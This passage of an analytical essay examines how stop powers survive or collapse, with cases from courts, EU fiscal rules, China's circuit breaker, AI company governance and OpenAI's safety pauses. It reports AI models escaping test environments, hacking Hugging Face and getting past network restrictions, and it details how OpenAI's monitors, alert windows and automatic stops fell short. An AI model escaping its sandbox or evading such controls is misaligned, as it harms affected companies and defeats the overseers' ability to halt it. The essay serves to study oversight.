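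American lawyers argue about whether disuse can also weaken the legal right. Roisman (2016) explains in *Constitutional Acquiescence* that judges and officials settle disputes between the branches of government mainly by looking at past practice, and that they usually treat one branch's long silence as acceptance of what another has done. *The Two Edges of Tradition*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sums up half of the resulting doctrine as "use it or lose it". Prakash objects in *Against Constitution by Convention* that office-holders have no right to give away powers the Constitution assigns. Prakash may well be right about the law, but a court ruling that confirmed an old power would not by itself convince anyone that its holder would stand by it.

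The legislative veto let Congress cancel executive actions, including presidents' emergency declarations, without passing a new law, until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983. FAI's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) concludes that the real failure was that Congress had not used the veto effectively while it still could. It was written by a campaigner who used to blame the Court, as many reformers still do.

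A power to stop can go unused and still work, as the benign big guns show. The response when its holder raises a concern is better evidence of whether it works. A regulator's power to halt oil production is probably still working if a company repairs a rig after one telephone call, and probably not if the company's lawyers reply that nobody has halted a rig in forty years.

So a holder can lose a power by using it too boldly or by hardly using it. The obvious way to avoid both is to use it regularly in small cases, and one well-known theory of how new courts survive supports roughly that approach.

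### Courts that rule within what others will tolerate

A constitutional court can stop a government by striking down its laws and decrees, but it has no police force of its own. Mortenson writes in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* that many legal rules depend on what most people would call the target's voluntary compliance. Epstein, Shvetsova and Knight modelled how a court can work when it depends on such compliance in *The Role of Constitutional Courts* (2001).

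In the model, the president and each chamber of parliament have a preferred policy and a *tolerance interval* around it, the range of rulings they would accept because attacking the court would be worse for them than living with the ruling. The court is safe if its ruling falls where all the intervals overlap. For example, suppose rulings on presidential power are placed on a scale from 0 to 10. If the president will accept anything from 6 to 10 and parliament anything from 3 to 7, the court can safely rule between 6 and 7. If parliament will accept only 0 to 4, no ruling is safe, and a court that wants to survive should decline the case.

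The intervals widen, and politicians tolerate more, when the case matters less to them, when the court's earlier rulings in that area were clear and agreed, when the ruling is close to what the public wants, and when the public trusts the court. A court that keeps to safe cases should gain trust as politicians obey it, which lets it take on harder cases later. If it repeatedly rules outside the intervals, they shrink.

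Epstein and colleagues tested the model on Russia's Constitutional Court, founded in 1991 with very broad powers. One of its earliest rulings, in 1992, struck down President Boris Yeltsin's decree merging the police and the internal security forces. Yeltsin complied after "some coaxing" by the court's chair, Valerii Zor'kin. That March the court ruled against a referendum in the region of Tatarstan, which held the vote anyway. In 1992 and 1993, 18 of the court's 29 decisions concerned the division of power between president and parliament or relations with the regions. The researchers estimated that no ruling in those areas was safe.

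On 21 September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree and instructed the court not to meet. It met that day, and after three hours Zor'kin announced its ruling that the decree was grounds for removing Yeltsin from office. Yeltsin ignored the ruling and won the armed confrontation with parliament that followed. His chief of staff then telephoned Zor'kin to warn of possible criminal charges, and Zor'kin resigned as chair. Yeltsin suspended the court on 7 October.

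The September 1993 order was not the court's first ruling, or even its first against Yeltsin, and it never took effect because he did not obey it. The case is therefore a poor example of first-use collapse, in which a stop takes effect and the reaction to it then ends it.

The case shows that winning minor disputes, even ten of them, is little evidence that a stop authority would win a major one. To obey the court in 1992, Yeltsin had to give up a merged ministry, while in 1993 he would have had to give up the presidency. The court and its chair were the same both times, but in 1993 Yeltsin had far more reason to fight, and he commanded soldiers.

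The evidence for the wider theory is mixed. The court resumed work in March 1995 under a new law, and 30 of its 34 decisions in 1995 and 1996 were in areas the model classifies as safe. It refused, for example, to hear a challenge to the election rules during the 1995 campaign. One judge said openly that the court should not be "itching for a political fight". The court faced no serious attack in those years, and by 1998 Yeltsin was saying that he had to comply with a ruling he disliked.

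But Epstein and colleagues estimated the tolerance intervals partly from how events turned out. Their "clinching" evidence that the public stood closer to Yeltsin than to the court is that the court ended up on the losing side, so their model does little to explain that defeat. Other things had also changed by 1995. A new constitution had settled the largest dispute mostly in the president's favour, and Yeltsin's reform had added judges. Public trust is supposed to grow as a court behaves carefully, but only 10 percent of Russians said they generally trusted the court in January 1993, and surveys later in the decade found little change. Trochev (2008) argues instead that courts which rely on their reputation flourish only when a capable state supports them.

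Even if the advice is sound, a court that follows it by declining every case the president cares about will survive but won't stop the president. Epstein and colleagues see this as a way of saving up support for later. But each refusal also adds to a record of disuse, and the model gives no way to tell when the court has saved enough.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A target with enough power can also punish the holder, which raises C and warns anyone else thinking of ordering a similar stop. The AI company Anthropic says this happened to it in 2026, while the US government says it was protecting its supply chain.

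Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later talks about its Claude models, it sought assurances that the military would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that after the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic's limits were a narrow kind of stop authority that covered two uses of a product and applied to the armed forces.

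The Pentagon's central argument is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). This is a serious concern because a commander who depends on a tool has to worry about anyone who could withdraw it mid-operation, however good their motives. Many people would add that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses.

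Anthropic replied that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition Anthropic filed after an appeals court upheld the designation. In it, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that the Secretary had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On this view, the Pentagon could buy from someone else but could not label a supplier a danger for refusing its terms.

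The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority saw "ample support" for it. Because the two designations rest on different laws, both rulings could in principle be correct.

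Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ruling against Anthropic still stood then.

In the game's terms, Anthropic gave its order, the Pentagon resisted, and Anthropic has so far held firm despite heavy losses. Its authority has not collapsed, although a customer that can buy from other AI companies may never need the limits lifted. The courts are now helping to set C for those other companies. A supplier that refuses certain military uses risks losing its contract even if the courts strike down the designation. If they uphold it, the supplier also risks losing its sales to every contractor that would have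 used its models in work for the Pentagon.

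## Who can rewrite a stop power after it is used

In the last section's game, the holder's power stays the same while the two sides fight over it. In practice, the losing side can also try to change the rules. *Entrenchment* is how hard it is to amend or abolish a power, including just after someone has used it. If the target or its allies can quickly amend or repeal a power, it works only while they consent to it, however willing the holder is to stand firm.

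A stop power is most at risk of being rewritten in the days after it is used. Before then, hardly anyone has a reason to repeal it, because it has never hurt them. Afterwards, the target knows how much a stop hurts and has angry, organised supporters, while the evidence for the stop may still be secret. Governments are also prone to rewriting rules that have been used against them. European Union members rewrote their budget rules after France and Germany faced penalties under the old ones in 2003.

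Opponents of a stop power can replace its holder instead of rewriting the power. Nobody had to amend OpenAI's bylaws in November 2023, because most of the directors who had dismissed Altman were replaced by people who did not want to use the same power. Both the holder of a power and its wording therefore need protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made new arrangements since then, and these protect different things.

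### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through Class N shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments.

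Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It can therefore stop a chief executive indirectly, by replacing directors who refuse to dismiss him. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can act more directly by requiring safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

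The committee's power over anything except releases is less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The attack came from internal testing, so a halt on releases would not have prevented it. The committee also has a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which might cover such tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines that right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required".

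Shareholders can also remove the company's directors, but slowly. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders may remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26 percent of the shares at the restructuring. If every share has one vote and the Foundation objects, shareholders seeking a removal need about nine-tenths of the other shares. Even then, they would need more than a year to remove a majority of the board, and the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

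The weak point is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors, not the investors' power. In early September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. When the Foundation considers overruling the company, almost all its directors have therefore already taken part in the company's decision. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for at least two Foundation-only directors within a year, but with less than two months left, OpenAI had not named the second.

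The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a cut in its own Class N rights. The attorney general cannot veto these changes but could go to court during that time. OpenAI cannot abandon these undertakings on its own, because the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing.

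The safety committee has weaker protection. Its authority comes from a written consent of the Foundation's board, so the board can presumably narrow it. The Foundation must give advance notice of any material change, but the memorandum sets no minimum period, so one day's notice might be enough. If the two organisations amend the contract behind the approval right, they only have to send the amendment to the attorney general "promptly".

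Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. Using the power this way is better than never using it, and resembles the small, regular use that Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend. But these delays don't show how management would respond to one it thought ruinous.

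### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its stop authority belongs to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in Anthropic. The trust holds one Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, that share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board.

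The trust cannot halt a model or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by its own order. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They have to find directors who will act, and at times they have left themselves with too few. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust could fill four of the seven board seats in early October but had left one vacant. Its three directors sat with Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. The chief executive could break ties, and the three would have needed one more vote to dismiss Amodei unless his conflict of interest had kept him from voting. The trustees could fix this by filling the vacant seat.

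Management cannot easily remove the trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Investors have even less influence. The planned share sale would create a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new shares cannot dilute the Class F share. It would disappear if the holding company had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. The founders would use their vote to elect the directors the trust does not choose, so they could not simply vote out the trust's directors.

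Stockholders might be able to change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a process by which a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the concern that stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that under an earlier charter, one way to amend the arrangement required a majority of the founders' voting shares and a majority of an early class of investors' shares, among other conditions.

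Anthropic replaced that charter in September 2026. loops reads the new one as containing no stockholder override and requiring the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. If so, any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its October prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would vote through Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

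If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and the staff can rewrite the stop power together. The founders are its most likely target, and the staff would have to carry out the stop. Requiring both groups to agree still gives some protection, because the founders cannot rewrite the power alone. It would probably also slow them down, since seven founders could decide in an afternoon, but collecting votes from the whole staff would presumably take longer.

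The trust has appointed several directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. It has apparently never removed one against management's wishes, so its main power is untested.

### The pressures of November 2023, applied again

Suppose OpenAI's company board dismissed Altman tomorrow, and staff again threatened to leave for a partner that promised to match their shares. The Class N rights would survive, and investors could not remove the board in time to matter. But the staff's ability to leave would be as effective as it was in 2023. The 21-day notice would protect the directors very little because it covers amendments, not resignations, and nobody would need to amend anything if the directors gave up as their predecessors did.

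A decision to halt a release would be more likely to last. Staff keep their jobs and their leader during a delay, so a mass walkout is much less likely. If anyone complained about lost revenue, the directors could answer that the law bars them from considering it. They could still be persuaded by the argument executives made in 2023, that destroying the company would defeat its mission. If the dispute became serious, the Foundation's board could try to narrow the committee's authority or replace its chair.

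If the trust's directors at Anthropic put Amodei on leave and protests then drove them to resign, the trust would choose their successors. Altman, by contrast, was able to propose names for the OpenAI board that would supervise him. The power to choose replacements is probably the trust's biggest advantage over OpenAI's old board. It works only while the trustees themselves resist pressure, and they have not yet had to do so with most of the company against them.

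The founders' voting share would weaken some kinds of outside pressure. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, and public shareholders could not outvote the founders. But if the founders split, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and no majority of them could agree, the Class F votes would follow the public shareholders' vote, so investors could end up deciding the matter.

Partners would still control their funding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a walkout that hurt sales might also cut off funds. Employees who joined a rival would lose their Class E stock. The stock has no financial value, so losing it would hardly deter anyone with a generous offer, but it gives a protester some reason to stay and vote. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to destroy the company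 to get their way, while Anthropic's staff, together with the founders, might be able to overrule the trust legally and stay at the company.

### When the stop itself is the mistake

When a stop power is hard to rewrite, its holder's mistakes are also hard to correct. Trustees who choose their own successors could dismiss a good chief executive over a personal quarrel or to gain influence, and ordinary shareholders could do nothing. Anthropic's lawyers defended the stockholder override in 2023 for this reason, calling it "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. A higher supermajority makes both justified and unjustified stops harder to undo.

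Entrenchment can also protect the wrong people. The founders' 50.1 percent, for example, shields the executives whom the trust might one day need to stop. Not For Private Gain similarly argues that if most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, its Class N shares chiefly strengthen those directors against large investors such as Microsoft.

These are good reasons not to make a stop permanent, but weaker reasons to let its target repeal it in a week. One compromise is a time limit. For thirty days, for example, only the holder could lift the stop, and after that it would lapse unless the holder renewed it. The time limit would reduce the damage from a mistaken stop. The holder needs the power to renew because the target might otherwise wait out the thirty days while the danger remains.

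The holder could also be required to give its reasons to an outside reviewer, such as a judge or regulator, within a few days. OpenAI's directors could have shown a reviewer the memo and screenshots they felt unable to publish. The reviewer might have found the evidence convincing or noticed gaps in it, but either way staff would have had a reason to wait. The California memorandum requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general when it wants to weaken the Foundation's rights, but it does not require the safety committee to justify a halt to anyone outside.

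The stop power itself could be protected by delaying changes to its rules for several weeks, or by applying them only to future stops. In the solvent factory, the new requirement for a minister's signature would then not have reopened the reactor with the faulty valves. The 21-day notice at OpenAI is a mild version, since it lets the attorney general respond before the Foundation agrees to a change.

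None of this helps if the holder can be frightened into lifting the stop or resigning. A stricter rule would also bind successors, so that a new board could not reverse a dismissal until the reviewer had reported. Under that rule, the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley could not have brought Altman back until WilmerHale had finished its review. But that review took about three months, and OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave within days of his dismissal. The rule would need a much faster reviewer and a board that had its evidence ready before it acted.

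## Automatic triggers and promises to pause

Time limits, reviewers and notice periods all leave somebody who can be frightened into lifting the stop. An *automatic trigger* is a rule that imposes the stop once events cross a stated threshold, without a fresh decision. The argument for it is that opponents have nobody to pressure if nobody has to choose to stop.

The argument for automatic triggers assumes four things. First, someone will notice that events have crossed the threshold and report it, even when the news is unwelcome. Second, the stop will follow without anyone's consent. Third, the rule will survive its first use, even though people who object to the stop can still press whoever has the power to repeal the rule. Fourth, the trigger will not make the danger worse.

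### The European Union's deficit fines

Countries that use the euro have agreed to keep their yearly budget deficits to 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Breaking this limit can lead to a fine, which is a penalty rather than a stop, but few rules have tested the idea of an automatic trigger in public for so long. In 1995 Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed automatic penalties for countries over the limit. Other governments, France above all, wanted ministers to keep the decision, and the agreement of 1997 gave it to them. The European Commission, the Union's executive, could recommend each step towards a fine, but finance ministers had to approve it by two-thirds of their weighted votes, with the accused country excluded from the vote.

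The first penalty was to be a deposit, which the country would lose if it had not corrected the deficit after two years. The deposit was 0.2 percent of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3 percent, up to 0.5 percent of GDP. A country with a deficit of 4 percent would have owed 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 percent of GDP, which for Germany in 2003 was more than €6 billion.

By the autumn of 2003 Germany and France were over the deficit limit for the second year running. The Commission recommended that ministers find the two countries' efforts inadequate and order specific corrections, which was the last step before a deposit. On 25 November the recommendations failed to get two-thirds of the votes. Germany and France could each vote on the other's case. The ministers then agreed to hold both procedures "in abeyance" in return for promises to cut the deficits.

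The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' agreement because they could not replace the treaty's procedure with one of their own. But the court also held that it had nothing to annul where ministers had failed to reach the required majority, so they could lawfully block a penalty by not voting for it. After the ruling, the Commission took no further steps against either country. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules, allowing longer deadlines and a wider range of mitigating circumstances.

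After the euro area's debt crisis, the Union reversed its voting rule for fines. Under a 2011 law, a fine that the Commission recommended for a euro country would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. Blocking a penalty now required a large majority instead of just over a third of the votes. This was about as close to an automatic trigger as the governments were likely to accept.

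Spain and Portugal tested the procedure in 2016. Spain's deficit the year before had been about 5 percent of GDP, and Portugal's about 4.4 percent. In July the ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action, which obliged the Commission to propose a fine. The normal amount was 0.2 percent of GDP, but the law allowed the Commission to reduce or cancel it if the country gave reasons. Both countries did, and the Commission set the fines at zero. The ministers let that stand. The voting rule now made it hard to overturn a lenient decision, since imposing a real fine would have required a large majority.

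The Commission had decent arguments. Both countries were recovering from a severe slump, and a fine would have added to the deficits it was meant to punish. Portugal got its deficit below 3 percent that same year without paying anything. Still, the 2011 law had shifted the pressure from the finance ministers to the Commission, which had been the strict party in 2003. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said two months earlier that France kept getting leeway "because it is France".

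The 3 percent threshold itself caused little trouble, because everyone could see that the countries had crossed it. The weakness was that someone still had to decide whether to impose a penalty. Each time the governments narrowed one person's discretion, discretion reappeared at another step in the procedure.

### China's stock-market circuit breaker

A computer can enforce a threshold without human approval. Stock exchanges do this with *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading after a large fall. China adopted one after its market crashed in the summer of 2015. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent.

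The rule took effect on the first trading day of 2016, Monday 4 January. Soon after lunch the index had fallen 5 percent, and trading stopped. About six minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed. On Thursday the index fell 5 percent within a quarter of an hour of the opening. After the break, trading resumed for only a minute or two before the market closed for the day. That evening the securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker, saying that it had done more harm than good.

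Both halts worked, and nobody interfered with either while it lasted. No broker's complaint could have reopened the market on Monday afternoon. But the rule itself collapsed because the regulator could suspend it overnight. In the terms of the last section, the stop was automatic but poorly entrenched.

It is harder to say whether the regulator had good grounds for abandoning the halts. They were supposed to give traders time to calm down, but the regulator concluded that they were doing the opposite. It cited a *magnet effect*, in which traders sell faster as a halt approaches and so push prices down towards the threshold. If the halts were making the danger worse, the regulator was right to withdraw them. But it had only two days' experience to go on, and it decided within hours, while shareholders were furious.

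### Why a halt might attract the price

The simplest explanation is that shareholders fear being locked in. If a 5 percent loss halts trading, a shareholder who might need cash that afternoon has a reason to sell at a 4 percent loss. If many shareholders sell for this reason, their selling triggers the halt.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) that the effect can arise without panic or a sudden need for cash. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. Suppose an optimist has 100 of her own money, borrows 50 and holds 150 in shares. She can avoid losing everything by selling as prices fall, but only while the market is open. If it closes, a large enough fall before it reopens would leave her owing more than she owns.

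The model assumes that neither group will accept any risk of being wiped out. An optimist must therefore sell the extra 50 in shares by the time trading halts. Only the pessimists can buy them, and they will pay only what they consider fair, so the price at the halt is lower than it would have been at the same moment in an open market.

Investors foresee that a halt will force a sale at the pessimists' lower price, so that price starts to push the market down before the halt arrives. Close to the threshold, a small piece of bad news makes the forced sale much more likely, and the price reacts more strongly than the news alone would justify. The added volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. The effect is stronger when the pessimists own only a small share of the wealth, because the optimists then largely set the normal price and the drop to the pessimists' price is larger.

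January 2016 fits this account, especially Thursday's rush from 5 to 7 percent. The two thresholds were so close together that traders returning from the 15-minute break knew the market might shut for the day at any moment. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, because China's currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. On the following Monday, with no circuit breaker, the index fell another 5 percent, so a drop of that size could happen without a magnet effect. The index also stopped short of 7 percent, which gives the magnet theory some support, though only from a single day.

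Studies of other markets have often failed to find the effect. In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), David Abad and Roberto Pascual found that Spanish share prices did not speed up as they neared their limits. But a Spanish share that hits its limit goes into an auction lasting a few minutes, so its owner has little reason to fear being locked in. American circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, and the exchanges' own working group reported a year later that the halts had worked as intended, with no significant magnet effect. The thresholds were falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent. Only the last would have closed the market for the day, and the market did not fall by even 13 percent on any of the four days.

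These results are compatible if the size of the magnet effect depends on how long a halt keeps people from trading and how close the next threshold is. The effect would then be mostly a design flaw. American exchanges had a similar problem when their circuit breaker first stopped trading, in October 1997, and the market closed early after a fall of about 7 percent. They kept the breaker and widened its thresholds the next year, as China's regulator could have done.

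An AI developer that expects to have to halt once a test shows a certain capability could similarly be tempted to postpone the test, or to finish training before anyone runs it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

AI companies' safety policies contain promises that look a lot like automatic triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. If a model reaches a Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

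This promise leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. A group of staff appointed by OpenAI's leaders reviews the test results and uses "holistic judgment" to make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he names, then decides, and can do so without the group. The board may reverse the decision. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* a standard, so the company could in principle end it by writing one, although a separate clause requires adequate safeguards throughout development. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own. It must then announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk has not meaningfully grown.

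OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and has done so. Before April 2025, it had said it would not release any model above "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. The new version allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. In it, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. As OpenAI (2026) explained in May, the framework includes practices that the law does not currently require.

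### A breach that did not set off the rule

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several missed chances to stop the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, a team saw a model reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team closed one route out, and the company soon rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. The leaders handling the outage didn't know what the earlier team had seen. By 8 July the models had found another way out, and they broke into Hugging Face over the following days. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on 19 July.

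The early July break in testing ended with the real problem unsolved, but nobody had fought to end it. The people in charge thought they had fixed the fault. An automatic trigger tied to unauthorised internet access might have helped in May, but the framework had none because its thresholds measure what a model can do rather than what it does.

In the breach, models found unknown flaws and used them to attack a real company with nobody directing them, which sounds a lot like the definition of Critical. OpenAI did not give the main model that label, but compared it in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High. The difference may be justified, since many copies of the model had worked together under reduced safeguards, and people could disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. But a threshold that leaves room for this disagreement is much less precise than 3 percent of GDP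 or 7 percent of a share index.

The stops that followed were therefore new decisions. OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could resume.

### The August pause

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter security controls and a pause in Astra work that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

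The slowdown was milder than the words "halt further development" suggest. OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out reaching the threshold, and that it had specified the new controls at the same time. On that reading, the condition for ending the halt was met almost as soon as the halt began, and all that remained was to check which Astra projects complied.

On 18 August the company disclosed a larger stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on trial, error and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically",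 but in its own post it named the breach and Astra as the two main developments behind them.

The scope of the pause suggests that managers were using their judgment, with the framework as one reason among several. Applied strictly, the rule would have halted all work on Astra and nothing else, but OpenAI let some Astra work continue and also held back training that the rule did not obviously cover.

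OpenAI decided how long the stop lasted. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new security requirements in place, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally designated Astra as Critical, meaning that the model had crossed the threshold. The same post judged its safeguards good enough for release, so the designation had nothing left to halt.

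The rule may have worked well, since OpenAI prepared the safeguards on a suspicion, before any formal finding. But OpenAI could equally have timed the finding so that it would have no downside for the company. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that it had met the standard.

The pause also caused OpenAI fairly little disruption, at least compared with losing a chief executive. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a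 positive sign but argued that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety standard, instead of a fixed delay.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI's August announcement also contained a rule for individual runs. An automated system monitors what models do and, where it can, their written reasoning. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

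The rule requires colleagues who want to continue a run to show within half an hour that nothing is wrong. With an ordinary alarm, a worried engineer has to persuade them that something is wrong before they interrupt an expensive run. Under the rule, the run should stop when the evidence is unclear, and stalling doesn't help a researcher who wants to continue, because the run pauses when the half hour is up.

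The rule is still not an automatic trigger. The Next Web reported that a run "stops" if staff cannot clear the alarm, but under OpenAI's wording a person has to stop it. The monitor also has to rate the alarm as severe before the half-hour begins. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity, which is a separate period, so close to an hour could pass between the first sign and the pause even if everyone follows the rule.

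On 20 September a research model in a training run got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes the response, drawing on OpenAI's incident report. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically at that point, but it continued until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

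If the alert counted as severe, as one would expect when a model escapes onto the internet, staff overran their half-hour limit by roughly two hours. OpenAI reported that the failure of the automatic stop had led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The automatic mechanism may therefore have made the human response worse, since people who see that a run has not stopped automatically can reasonably wonder whether there was a good reason for it to continue.

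OpenAI has since relied more on automation. It now trains its frontier models offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

### The second pause

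After the September escape, OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the conditions for resuming, which required the company to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack the system itself to look for others. This pause was broader than the one in August and was still in force on 28 September, when Zinner wrote about it.

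No capability threshold had forced OpenAI to act this time. The escape had contradicted the written safety argument for the run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Somebody then had to decide that this mattered for every other run too. OpenAI also chose to start a fresh run rather than resume training the escaped model. As Zinner points out, training in the old run had already penalised such behaviour, but the model had escaped anyway.

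The second pause makes the first look less successful. OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August because it believed its new controls were adequate, and 23 days later a model got through a gap in them. The first pause had ended before the company had fully fixed the problem that prompted it, although it had not collapsed, since nobody forced OpenAI to end it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company then used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found more routes to the internet. The post also covers the resumption of frontier training.

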